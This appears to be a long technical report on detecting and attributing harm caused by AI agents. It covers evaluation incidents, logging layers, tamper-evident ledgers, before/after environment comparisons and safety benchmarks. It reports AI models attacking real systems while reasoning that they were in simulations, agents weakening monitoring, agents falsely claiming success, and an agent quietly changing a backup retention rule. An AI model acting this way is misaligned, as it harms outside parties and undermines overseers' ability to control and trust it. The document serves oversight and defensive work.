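Anthropic began its search without an alert to follow up. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it started checking past cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which its model Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found the first suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. By July 24, it had identified three incidents.

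Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six were involved in the incidents, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Four of those six runs affected the same organisation. The earliest incidents dated from April.

Anthropic used test environments from a partner company, Irregular. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies left the connection open. Neither company knew this, so neither had much reason to look for traffic to real systems. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

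Some of the evidence was explicit in the models' written reasoning. In all four runs against the first organisation, the model eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. Before uploading its malicious package to PyPI, Mythos 5 wrote that the upload would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. In the third incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anyone reading any of these transcripts at the time would have had reason to investigate.

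OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic by giving it something specific to look for, which was whether an agent in a supposedly sealed environment had reached the internet. A reviewer can check a very large number of transcripts for this quickly. Because the search was so specific, Anthropic's count doesn't show how many of the 141,006 runs caused other kinds of harm, such as damage inside an environment where the agent was allowed to work.

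On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and began notifying the three organisations. The two it initially reached had not detected the activity, and it was still trying to reach the third. PyPI had removed the package after about an hour, but the package was uploaded from an account Claude had created, and Anthropic does not mention any warning from PyPI. Anthropic later gave the PyPI team the technical details.

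### Which signals led to action?

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of action | Intrusion on July 11–13 | July 25–28 | Earliest incidents in April |
| First signal | Staff observation around May 26, before the intrusion; then alerts on June 27 and July 5. After it, anomaly signals at Hugging Face and an identity alert at OpenAI on July 19 | Probably a public warning about the code; inside AISI, the Tor alert on July 28 | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, which prompted a review from July 23 |
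| Who noticed the harm | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI on July 20 | A student and the project's maintainer; then AISI's security and evaluation teams | Anthropic's reviewers; PyPI's systems had already removed one package |
| Attribution | July 20, through matching credentials, a server name and a storage account | July 28, when the evaluation team reviewed the run | July 24, from Anthropic's own transcripts |
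| Notification | Hugging Face told the public on July 16 and also told law enforcement; OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | AISI told GitHub before publishing on August 4, and also contacted other affected parties | Anthropic began notifying the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30 |
| Time before the operator knew | 9 days from the start of the intrusion | About 3 days at most | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |

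The kind of signal doesn't explain the differences in response very well. Network monitoring produced both the June 27 alert at OpenAI and the July 28 alert at AISI, but the evaluation continued after the first, and everything stopped within an hour of the second. At AISI, the people running the test read the agent's activity immediately and found an effect on a real outsider. OpenAI's responders in June had found activity on an internal research network, which is easier to regard as a test getting out of hand.

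AISI also had advantages that had little to do with its procedures. It had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents. Its Tor alert came a week after OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident, when any evaluator would have been quick to suspect its own agents. AISI might have responded more slowly to the same alert in June.

The July 5 availability alert was a crude signal, since a server can fail under heavy load for many reasons, most of them ordinary. But the outage made people examine the server, and they found the unauthorised account. The identity alert on July 19 was probably harder to dismiss, because even an agent in a hacking test has little legitimate reason to make unusual requests through the company's own account and permission systems.

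Demir and the maintainer examined the harmful change itself on GitHub. They could judge the code by what it would do, without needing to know that an agent had written it or to have access to the agent's transcript. This is a strength of human review, but it works only if somebody looks at the right moment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

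The internal alerts, by contrast, responded to by-products of the agents' actions, such as unusual traffic, load or account activity. An agent that does harm through ordinary-looking connections may produce none of these. Anthropic's incidents are the best evidence for this concern. The models used basic techniques over an open connection, and neither Anthropic nor the two victims it first reached had noticed the incidents.

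OpenAI argues that better monitoring of its models' written reasoning would have made a large difference. It had focused this monitoring on its internal coding agents, and has since extended it to training runs and evaluations. OpenAI claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after the incident, so catching it would be weaker evidence that the system works than catching an incident its designers had not seen. METR did not check claims in OpenAI's report.

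An extra alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the intrusion and decided to let the evaluation continue. Its new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. OpenAI expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the run if it had been in force on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. It will also stop some harmless experiments, but OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate from which to judge how many.

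Difficulty with the assigned task was a less obvious signal. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to a real one.

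An operator with too many transcripts to read could therefore start with those from agents that got stuck, but would still miss some cases. AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, and Mythos 5 uploaded its package after spotting what looked like an opening in the exercise.

### Three cases from security tests

These incidents are a poor sample of the harm that agents do. All three operators were testing models' ability to attack computers, with some safeguards turned off, and the models did the kind of harm that security teams are trained to look for. An agent that deletes the wrong backups during an office task doesn't need Tor or an administrator account, and might not trigger any of the alerts in the table.

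The sample also contains only incidents that somebody discovered. Nobody knows how many other runs did harm, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of harmful runs any of these methods would find. The cases aren't independent either, because OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to look for its own. According to Axios, Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and OpenAI has reviewed millions of its models' runs, so the count may rise simply because more people are looking.

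Lu and Bengio recount one case from ordinary use, which ABC News had reported. An Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the list. The man, now third, immediately asked the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't restore the other person's place.

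## What must be logged to trace an effect back to an agent?

The man in Australia knew at once which agent had cancelled a stranger's gym reservation, because he had only one agent and had just given it the instruction. A company with hundreds of runs a day usually sees only the effect at first, such as a missing file or an angry customer, and has to find out what caused it. To do this, it needs a provenance record, which links an effect to the action, run, agent and instruction that produced it. The company normally has to assemble that record from several logs, which different programs write for different purposes.

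### What each layer records

The transcript is often the only place where the instruction and the action appear together, but it can omit some of the model's tool calls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, unmodified. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 transcripts lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing. The harness never executed the rejected calls, so this gap hides attempts more than damage.

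Many companies route tool calls through a gateway, a server between the agent and the services it uses, which can log each call independently of the harness. A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*), so it misses calls to tools that run locally.

Those local actions appear in the operating system's records of processes, files and system calls (a program's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system). If an agent runs a script, the gateway may log one command while the operating system logs every file that the script changes. Changes on other computers appear in the logs of the services that made them.

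| Layer | Records | Misses | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Instruction, messages, tool calls and results | What a script did after the call; anything the harness drops | Yes, it supplies much of the content, and it may be able to edit the file |
| Tool gateway | Calls with their arguments, results and times | Local tools and calls that go around the gateway | Only through its requests, if the gateway runs on a separate machine |
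| Operating system | Processes, file changes, system calls | The instruction; effects on other computers | Yes, if it gains administrator rights |
| Network | Destinations, times, amounts of data | Usually the content of encrypted traffic | Only by sending traffic, if another machine keeps the log |
| Identity and cloud audit | Credential, request, resource, outcome | Which of several users of a credential made the request | Yes, if its credential covers the logging settings |
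| Application and database | Changed records, sometimes with old and new values | Who was behind the application's own account | Often, if it has database administrator rights |

An operator can log every layer and still omit the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit log, which include the action requested but not those arguments. OWASP, a software security foundation, does ask for them in its guidance. With only the draft's minimum fields, the company that hosts the online shop would have a list of 60 deletions but could not tell which snapshots they removed.

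### How to join the records

The same event has a tool call number in the transcript, a process number in the operating system, and a request number from the cloud provider. To connect these records, an operator can give every agent and every run a separate identity and create a trace identifier when the task starts. Each piece of software that handles a call then copies the trace identifier into its own log and passes it on.

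*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026), a study of security exposure in long agent runs, gives explicit rules for linking events. One rule links a write with any later read of the same stored item. Another links a tool result containing an identifier, such as a transaction number, with a later call that uses it. Both rules depend on exact matches, so an investigator doesn't have to guess which events are connected.

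Without shared identifiers, the investigator has to infer the connection between an agent and an effect. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring system by Zheng, Yu and colleagues, traces each process back to the parent that started it, looks for system activity within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply recur in the system calls. The time window helps with immediate effects but not with a job that the agent schedules for days later. Using such a narrow window on logs from different machines would also require closely synchronised clocks, since an error of one second could make an effect appear to precede its cause.

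OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing shared names for these records. Its conventions for agents describe operations such as invoking an agent, planning, and executing a tool. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. These include passing a trace identifier from the agent's side to the tool's.

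The conventions are usable but not final. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and by August 21 they still had "Development" status and no official release, according to Wang. An operator who wants to combine logs from two vendors should therefore pin the version each one uses and test whether the fields match. The conventions also don't produce logs, so a record will be missing if the framework's developers haven't added code to emit it.

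### From a missing snapshot to an instruction

On day 23, the engineer at the hosting company knows only that a restore has failed. Suppose that day 0 was March 5. The cloud provider's log contains these two lines about one of the 11 lost backups:

```
cloud  03-01 01:00:04  CreateSnapshot  snap-0b71  source=vol-orders  by=backup-job
cloud  03-05 14:07:31  DeleteSnapshot  snap-0b71  result=ok  by=storage-maint
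```

The first line shows that the snapshot was a copy of the order database's disk. The second gives the time of the deletion and the credential used, `storage-maint`. The agent shares this credential with the nightly clean-up script, so the line doesn't show which of them deleted the snapshot. The script normally runs at 02:00, which would make it an unlikely cause, but staff sometimes start it by hand.

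The engineer then searches the transcripts from that afternoon. One contains a successful call to delete `snap-0b71`, timestamped 14:06:52. She finds the same 39-second difference for the other 59 deletions, which is there because the clock on the agent's machine was slow. It is now day 25. She could make the match only because the company had kept the transcript and the agent had deleted each snapshot by name in a separate call.

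Suppose instead that the company had given each run its own credential, synchronised its clocks, and used a gateway and a trace identifier. The engineer could then read these lines from top to bottom, moving back in cause from the deletion to the instruction:

```
cloud       14:07:31.420  DeleteSnapshot snap-0b71  ok  by=cost-agent/run-882  request=c-5f02
gateway     14:07:31.655  delete_snapshot snap-0b71  request=c-5f02  call=37  trace=t-4410
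transcript  14:07:31.102  call=37  delete_snapshot(snap-0b71)  trace=t-4410
transcript  14:03:44.318  call=2   list_snapshots: snap-0b71 name=orders size=200GB  trace=t-4410
transcript  14:02:10.006  instruction="Cut our cloud storage costs"  from=m.osei  trace=t-4410
```

The cloud provider has no field for the company's trace identifier, so the gateway saves the provider's request number, `c-5f02`, next to that identifier. The gateway's line leads to call 37 in the transcript. Call 2 is the listing the agent based its choice on, and the last line identifies the person who gave the instruction. Tracing the deletions this way takes minutes. If a script had bypassed the gateway to make the deletions, the credential in the first line would still identify the run, and the operating system's process records could connect the script to the agent that started it.

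A shared credential causes more trouble when more agents use it. By design, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal package server where agents left notes for one another. If a server's log identifies users only by such a credential, it can't show which agent left a particular note. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent a unique identity, a named owner, a record of who approved it, and a list of the credentials it uses. Separate credentials also let responders revoke one during an incident without stopping every other agent.

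Sometimes the logs can't be joined, and the investigator should be willing to leave the question open. Zhao illustrates this with an invented law-office agent whose employer requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. For one email, the logs from the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all show the same recipient and attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery. For another, the agent's log has neither an approval nor an identifier to match, and a storage migration has destroyed the authorisation server's log for that hour. Zhao classifies the second email as undecidable and asks the auditor to name the missing record, which is more useful than a guess because it tells the firm what to fix.

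### Tracing inside the operating system

Several recent systems build part of the provenance record automatically from Linux kernel events. They use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program for safety before accepting it. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares the main ways of capturing such events and finds that only eBPF fully meets the paper's requirements for efficiency, visibility and safety.

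AgentSight uses eBPF to capture both the agent's decrypted exchanges with the model and the system activity that follows. In tests with the coding agent Claude Code, it added 3.4% to the time needed to examine a code repository, 4.9% to a programming task and 0.4% to a compilation. These figures are rough because Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without. In a staged attack, AgentSight captured the chain of events from a malicious web page to the theft of a system file. This shows that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report neither recall nor the rate of wrong connections.

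A harder case arises when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program reads it later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, handle this by marking processes and files. A process that an agent starts inherits its mark, a marked process marks any file it writes, and a process that reads a marked file becomes marked as well. When a marked process ends, its parent also receives the mark. Let $\tau^{(k)}$ be a row of ones and zeros that shows which processes and files carry a mark before event $k$, and let $C^{(k)}$ be a matrix with a single one that links the event's source to its destination. Then

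$$\tau^{(k+1)} = \tau^{(k)} \lor \left(\tau^{(k)} \otimes C^{(k)}\right),$$

where $\otimes$ is matrix multiplication with true-or-false values and $\lor$ means "or". The equation can add a mark but never remove one. On a busy machine, the marks could therefore spread to many programs that the agent barely influenced. Cui and colleagues accept some of these false connections so as not to lose the trail when a short-lived process disappears.

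In a test of Agent-Warden, a script started by the agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent monitoring script then read it. Langfuse, a tool that traces activity inside the application, didn't connect the later read to the agent. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 of its runs on each of two types of processor. But the researchers had written the sequence themselves and knew what the graph should look like, so the result shows that the reconstruction is repeatable but is only weak evidence of recall on unfamiliar work. The average added running time ranged from 0.2% to 3.5%. The lower figure is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, so it may be noise.

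Agent-Warden doesn't track files that programs access by mapping them into memory, or input and output through io_uring, a faster Linux interface. It can also lose the marks on files when the machine restarts or runs short of memory, so a file that an agent leaves behind may have lost its mark by the time another program reads it three weeks later. Agent-Warden also wouldn't record the deletion of the shop's snapshots, because that happened in the cloud provider's systems and Agent-Warden doesn't yet cover network connections. Kernel tracing is most useful for agents that work on local files and run code. For agents that mainly call remote services, separate credentials and the services' own audit logs will probably be more useful.

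### What a hash chain proves

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the logs. An append-only log accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. A hash chain makes changes detectable if somebody manages to make them anyway. A hash function $H$, such as SHA-256, turns any input into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different input with the same fingerprint. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash before it:

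$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{record}_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

If someone changes entry 500 and leaves the hashes alone, $h_{500}$ no longer matches. If they correct $h_{500}$, then $h_{501}$ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. But a person or agent that can rewrite the whole log can recompute every hash from entry 500 onwards, and the altered chain will pass the check. To prevent this, someone else has to keep a copy of a recent hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, makes its latest hash available so operators can store it elsewhere.

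In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events to test which safeguards would reveal the change. A plain hash chain revealed it at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later hash depended on that entry. Saving a combined fingerprint for each batch of 100 events revealed changes to the last entry too. Neither method revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. Detecting forks required publishing the batch fingerprints, in this case on a public blockchain, so that everyone could compare their version with the same reference.

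Even an intact hash chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since the software wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of another coding harness, aider, and then made the harness falsify what it wrote. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted an invented sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28. Zhao similarly notes that integrity and completeness need separate tests, since no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

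### A second record beyond the agent's reach

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a separate process that logs every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. They call this log a ledger. If $L$ is the set of items in the ledger and $T$ the set in the transcript, then $L \setminus T$ contains what is missing from the transcript and $T \setminus L$ contains what was added to it. Each transcript format also needs a short list of exemptions for text that the harness may legitimately write itself.

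This comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. The researchers then settled their rules before testing them on 84 new runs with a model from a different company. The ledger revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for added material raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered transcripts. The check for omissions flagged 15 of those transcripts, but SWE-agent had dropped something from each one. In an earlier test, the method flagged 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts when it used only the exemptions chosen beforehand, and adding more exemptions reduced this to one. Operators will therefore probably need to tune the rules for each harness.

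Careful reading is a poor substitute for the ledger. Twenty people read altered and unaltered transcripts without it, with three people assigned to each transcript. By majority vote, they recognised 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered transcripts. One model recognised 49%, with false alarms on 5%.

Recording only the messages to and from the model would not have been enough. In a further experiment, the researchers changed the output of failing software tests to make them appear to pass. They did this before the output reached the model or the transcript, so the ledger's copy of the messages also contained the false result. But the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code exposed the deception in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

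All of this assumes the agent and its harness can't alter the ledger. In October 2026, according to NDTV, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened monitoring during internal coding tasks. The logs and the settings that turn logging on and off should therefore be kept outside the agent's reach, on a separate machine and under a credential the agent never holds. Dai and colleagues enforced this separation in the 84 new runs by giving each run only one route to the outside, through the logging software. Attempts to connect by any other route failed. An alert should also go off if a logger suddenly stops recording.

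This separation protects the log from the agent but not from the operator, who may have reasons to hide what happened. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the append-only log. The model's supplier may be able to help. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's stored copies of 708 model calls from the new runs, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

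### Cost, privacy and volume

Logging at every layer may slow an agent's tasks only slightly, even if it slows individual system calls by a larger percentage. The monitor in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) added 18.2% to the time taken by a system call it watched, and 4.6% for programs it wasn't aimed at. About 70% of the added time for watched programs came from working out the full path of each file. But the system call takes only about 1.3 microseconds, and an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, which helps explain why AgentSight added only a few percent to the time taken by whole tasks.

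Storage is also manageable for short records. The full version of Agent Flight Recorder took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging, so a million events would fill about half a gigabyte. Complete copies of messages take much more space. Dai and colleagues' ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the transcripts it checked, partly because it kept every version when a harness repeatedly rewrote its file. The larger burden may be passing a trace identifier through old software that has no place for one, which these measurements don't include.

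Privacy is a more serious objection. A log with every prompt, email and database record is a second copy of the company's most sensitive data, and an attractive target for attackers. OpenTelemetry doesn't record message content by default, which is sensible as long as the operator still records identifiers such as the snapshot's number, because an investigator can't join the logs without them.

An operator can also store the content separately in encrypted form. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys. *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes and decisions, and the chain still passes verification. These designs reduce the exposure but don't remove it, because the remaining times and names may still identify people, and a court that obtains the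 key for a whole batch in Agent Flight Recorder can read every event in it. Deletion also limits later investigations, since a company that had erased its transcripts after two weeks would have had little left to read on day 23.

The remaining objection is that the logs are too large for anyone to read. AgentSight filters out events from unrelated programs in the kernel, and in the staged attack it merged 521 events into 37. But a team of six coding agents still produced 3,153 events after merging. Giving each type of event its own fields also makes the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for a particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured log returned only the correct match. They had planted the failures and written the queries themselves, so a real investigation would probably be messier.

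Log volume matters less for attribution than for detection, because an investigator who knows that a snapshot is missing only has to follow the log entries that share its identifiers. Someone looking for unknown damage has no such starting point. Infosecurity Magazine suggests keeping less detailed records for low-risk agents, such as one that summarises public documents. That is reasonable if the operator judges risk by what the agent's credential allows, because an agent with a harmless-sounding task, such as cutting storage costs, may be able to delete backups.

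## How can comparing the environment before and after a run reveal unintended changes?

Comparing the environment before and after a run can reveal an unintended change, such as a missing backup, before anybody needs the backup. The operator records the environment before the run, records it again afterwards and lists the differences. The operator then removes from the list the changes that the task required and those that other people or programs made, and investigates the rest. Once an engineer knows that a backup is missing, she can follow its identifier through the logs to an agent and an instruction.

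### From two snapshots to a short list

A snapshot here is a record of the environment's condition, which can be as simple as a list. (The online shop's disk snapshots are called backups below to avoid confusion.) The operator first has to decide what to record. Recording everything is rarely practical. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* that capturing the full state at every step often takes too many resources. A reasonable limit is whatever the agent's credential allows it to change, including files, settings, permissions and scheduled jobs.

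The level of detail matters too. A list of names would have missed the container image that an agent replaced in OpenAI's cache, but a fingerprint of the image's contents would have changed. Fingerprints take up little space, but they don't show what changed and can't restore it, so an operator may want full copies of the few things it must not lose.

Suppose the company that hosts the online shop is more careful after the loss in March. In April, it gives its cost-cutting agent another job, deleting 40 redundant backups from a list. Before the run, a script records every backup and its source disk, every disk in use, and the rules for how long the company keeps its backups. The script runs again when the agent finishes, and the two records differ in 47 places.

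Forty of the differences are missing backups, all on the list. Another five are new disks that the cloud platform's automatic scaling added as traffic rose that afternoon, and the scaling log shows the same five. The remaining two are a missing backup of a test disk and a retention rule that now deletes backups after 30 days instead of 90.

The engineer looks up both in the cloud provider's audit log. A colleague deleted the test backup by hand while the agent was working. The agent changed the retention rule, presumably because keeping fewer backups also saves money. The new rule doesn't take effect until the next nightly clean-up, so the company hasn't lost anything yet, and she changes it back.

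In the notation used earlier, with $D$ for the differences and $R$ for the required changes, the company has calculated

$$\hat{E} = D(s_{\text{after}}, s_{\text{before}}) \setminus (R \cup B),$$

where $B$ contains the changes that others made. The result is an estimate of the side effects, and here only half of it was right, because the company didn't know about the colleague's deletion. But the comparison did find a latent effect on the day it arose, before anything had set it off.

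The comparison would have found nothing in March if the company had carelessly defined $R$ to include every deletion of an apparent duplicate. It would have subtracted all 60 deletions, including those of the 11 backups that nobody could replace. $R$ therefore needs to list particular items, or the snapshot needs to show which disk each backup came from.

### Before the agent, or without the agent?

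The company compared the environment with its starting state, so the colleague's deletion was included among the changes the agent might have caused. With that baseline, anything that happened during the run could be the agent's doing. The baseline can also hide damage. Suppose an agent switches off the nightly backup job during a run that lasts until morning. The list of backups is the same at the end as at the start, so comparing the two lists doesn't reveal that there would have been one more backup without the agent.

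This distinction comes from older research on side effects. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines for training an agent to avoid side effects, again using conveyor belts as examples. In one example, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so an agent that loses reward for changes has a reason to take the dish away.

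The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Suppose instead that the belt is carrying a vase towards the edge, and the agent's task is to rescue it. In the baseline, the vase breaks. The agent could therefore reduce its measured impact by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

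The stepwise inaction baseline prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as new damage.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) use the same stepwise comparison in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They consider a set of other goals that the agent might have had, and penalise an action $a$ in state $s$ according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

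$$\text{penalty}(s,a) \propto \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

Here $Q_i$ is the reward the agent could expect if it pursued goal $i$ from then on, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability instead measures how much harder other states of the world are to reach than they would have been under the baseline.

The baselines carry over to detection better than the penalties do. Researchers can calculate these penalties in small simulated worlds, but nobody can list every state that a company's cloud account might reach. A detector can still use a cruder version of the idea and prioritize irreversible changes. The perverse incentives matter less, because a comparison after the run doesn't reward the agent unless the operator later trains on the results. But if an agent makes a harmful change and then reverses it, the environment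 will still match the inaction baseline at the end.

A practical equivalent of stepwise comparison is to take a snapshot of the environment before and after each tool call. Colleagues and other programs change little in the environment within a few seconds, so its state just before the call is a good substitute for the state it would have been in without the call. The disadvantage is that this method requires many snapshots.

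The most direct way to estimate how the environment would have changed over a whole run without the agent is to run a control copy. In a test, the operator can start two identical environments and let the agent work in only one. Some differences will appear even between two copies without an agent, because programs write timestamps and generate random identifiers. Comparing the control with a third copy, also without an agent, shows how many such differences to expect.

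A live shop can't have a proper control copy, because each customer places an order only once. The operator has to predict what would have happened without the agent, or use logs to work out who made each change. The scaling log correctly shows that the platform added the five new disks. But if the agent's work created the load that triggered the scaling, the disks are side effects, because they wouldn't have appeared without that work. To rule this out, the engineer would need to check where the afternoon's traffic came from.

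### Benchmarks that look for a named harm

Benchmarks avoid most of the baseline problem by giving each test a fresh or restored environment in which nobody else is working. They usually check for particular changes instead of listing every difference.

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a real Linux system with 117 openly dangerous requests, such as stopping a remote-access service, and 702 disguised versions. For each request, the researchers specified in advance what success and failure would look like in the operating system. One model turns these descriptions into inspection commands, such as one that reports whether the firewall is active, and saves the results before and after the conversation. A second model compares the results with the descriptions. A third is given only the request and the agent's final reply, and judges whether the agent did what it was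 asked. Another model then restores the system so that damage from one test doesn't carry over into the next.

Six models carried out between 40.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 71.5% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of the 117 basic requests. In 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, the dangerous change had occurred although the agent's reply didn't count as compliance. Zhang and colleagues describe these cases as verbal refusals, but their rule gives the same label to an agent that agreed without confirming that it had finished, so some may be incomplete reports. Slightly more often, in 4.6% to 6.0% of cases, the agent claimed success but the system hadn't changed.

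People who reviewed 351 cases disagreed with 2.0% of the system check's verdicts and 4.0% of the verdicts on replies. Zhang and colleagues argue that the 2.0% error rate is too low to explain the mismatches, which total 8% to 10%. They are right about that rate, but an error in either verdict can create a mismatch, and the dangerous kind, in which an agent refuses a request it has already carried out, makes up only 3% to 5% of cases. Agents probably do this sometimes, but these figures can't establish how often.

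Restoring the system between tests also failed in 2.9% of the reviewed cases. A change left over from one test could then affect the verdict on the next.

*LITMUS* tests whether agents make harmful changes that someone has asked for. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for unintended damage, because 55 of its 496 tasks have no attacker and no harmful request. In these tasks, the user asks for something ordinary but leaves out a detail or is in a hurry, and the environment makes the obvious shortcut dangerous, for instance because the records are out of date or a deletion can't be reversed. Asking an agent to cut storage costs when it can delete the only backups would be a task of this kind.

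Each *AgentCanary* task runs in its own container, which can record the processes, file changes and network connections that follow each tool call. The task specifies which changes should and shouldn't occur. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the whole record and scores the outcome from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or less as unsafe.

Across 12 models, the average rate of unsafe outcomes ranged from 12.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 61.7% for GLM-4.7-Flash. These averages give equal weight to five groups of tasks. Four of the groups involve a malicious user, hidden instructions, corrupted memory or a compromised add-on, so the averages don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work. The best-performing model was also the judge, which is a little awkward. Li and colleagues chose it after a small internal trial in which its verdicts were the most stable and the closest to human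 ones.

Feng and colleagues use program code to decide whether a violation occurred. Each of their 1,600 test cases consists of a target violation $g$, a starting state $s_0$ that a script rebuilds in the same way for every run, and a short program $V_g$ that checks for the violation. The program ranks its evidence:

$$V_g = V_g^{\text{state}} \triangleright V_g^{\text{tool}} \triangleright V_g^{\text{reply}},$$

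where $\triangleright$ means "use the evidence on the left if it applies to this violation, and otherwise the evidence on the right". The environment state comes first because a tool call shows what the agent attempted but not whether it worked. The agent's reply counts only when the text is itself the violation, for example when it reveals a password. The services are still running during the check, so the program can query a mailbox or a payment ledger directly.

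In the attack tests, another model plays the attacker. If that model reports failure, the framework records no violation and doesn't run the check. This stops an overconfident attacker from inflating the count, but any harm the attacker didn't notice goes unrecorded. The harmless versions of the tests have a similar gap, because their checks cover only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that completed the task and also deleted an unrelated file could pass.

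Across four agent frameworks, the attacks succeeded in 90.6% of runs when the attacker could only send messages and in 93.9% when it could also alter what the tools returned. These rates show what a persistent attacker can achieve. They don't measure recall, which is the share of all the harm in those runs that the checks found.

### A clean snapshot after a real violation

A final check misses changes that have already disappeared, like the draft pull request at Hugging Face. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent editing a document runs a script called audit.py, which does its advertised job but also creates an unauthorised directory. A later clean-up step removes the directory before the run ends. The transcript shows only that the agent ran the script, and the final snapshot contains no trace of the directory. Such a violation can still do harm. If the directory had held a copied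 password for a few minutes, another program could have read it.

Fu and colleagues built a system called RAS-Eval that checks the environment throughout the run. Let $p_t$ be true if a forbidden condition holds at step $t$, for example if the directory exists. A check of the final state looks only at $p_T$, where $T$ is the last step. RAS-Eval can test whether the condition was ever true:

$$\mathbf{F}\,p \;=\; p_0 \lor p_1 \lor \cdots \lor p_T.$$

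The symbol $\mathbf{F}$, for "eventually", comes from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time and order. This language can also express rules such as "an approval must come before a payment".

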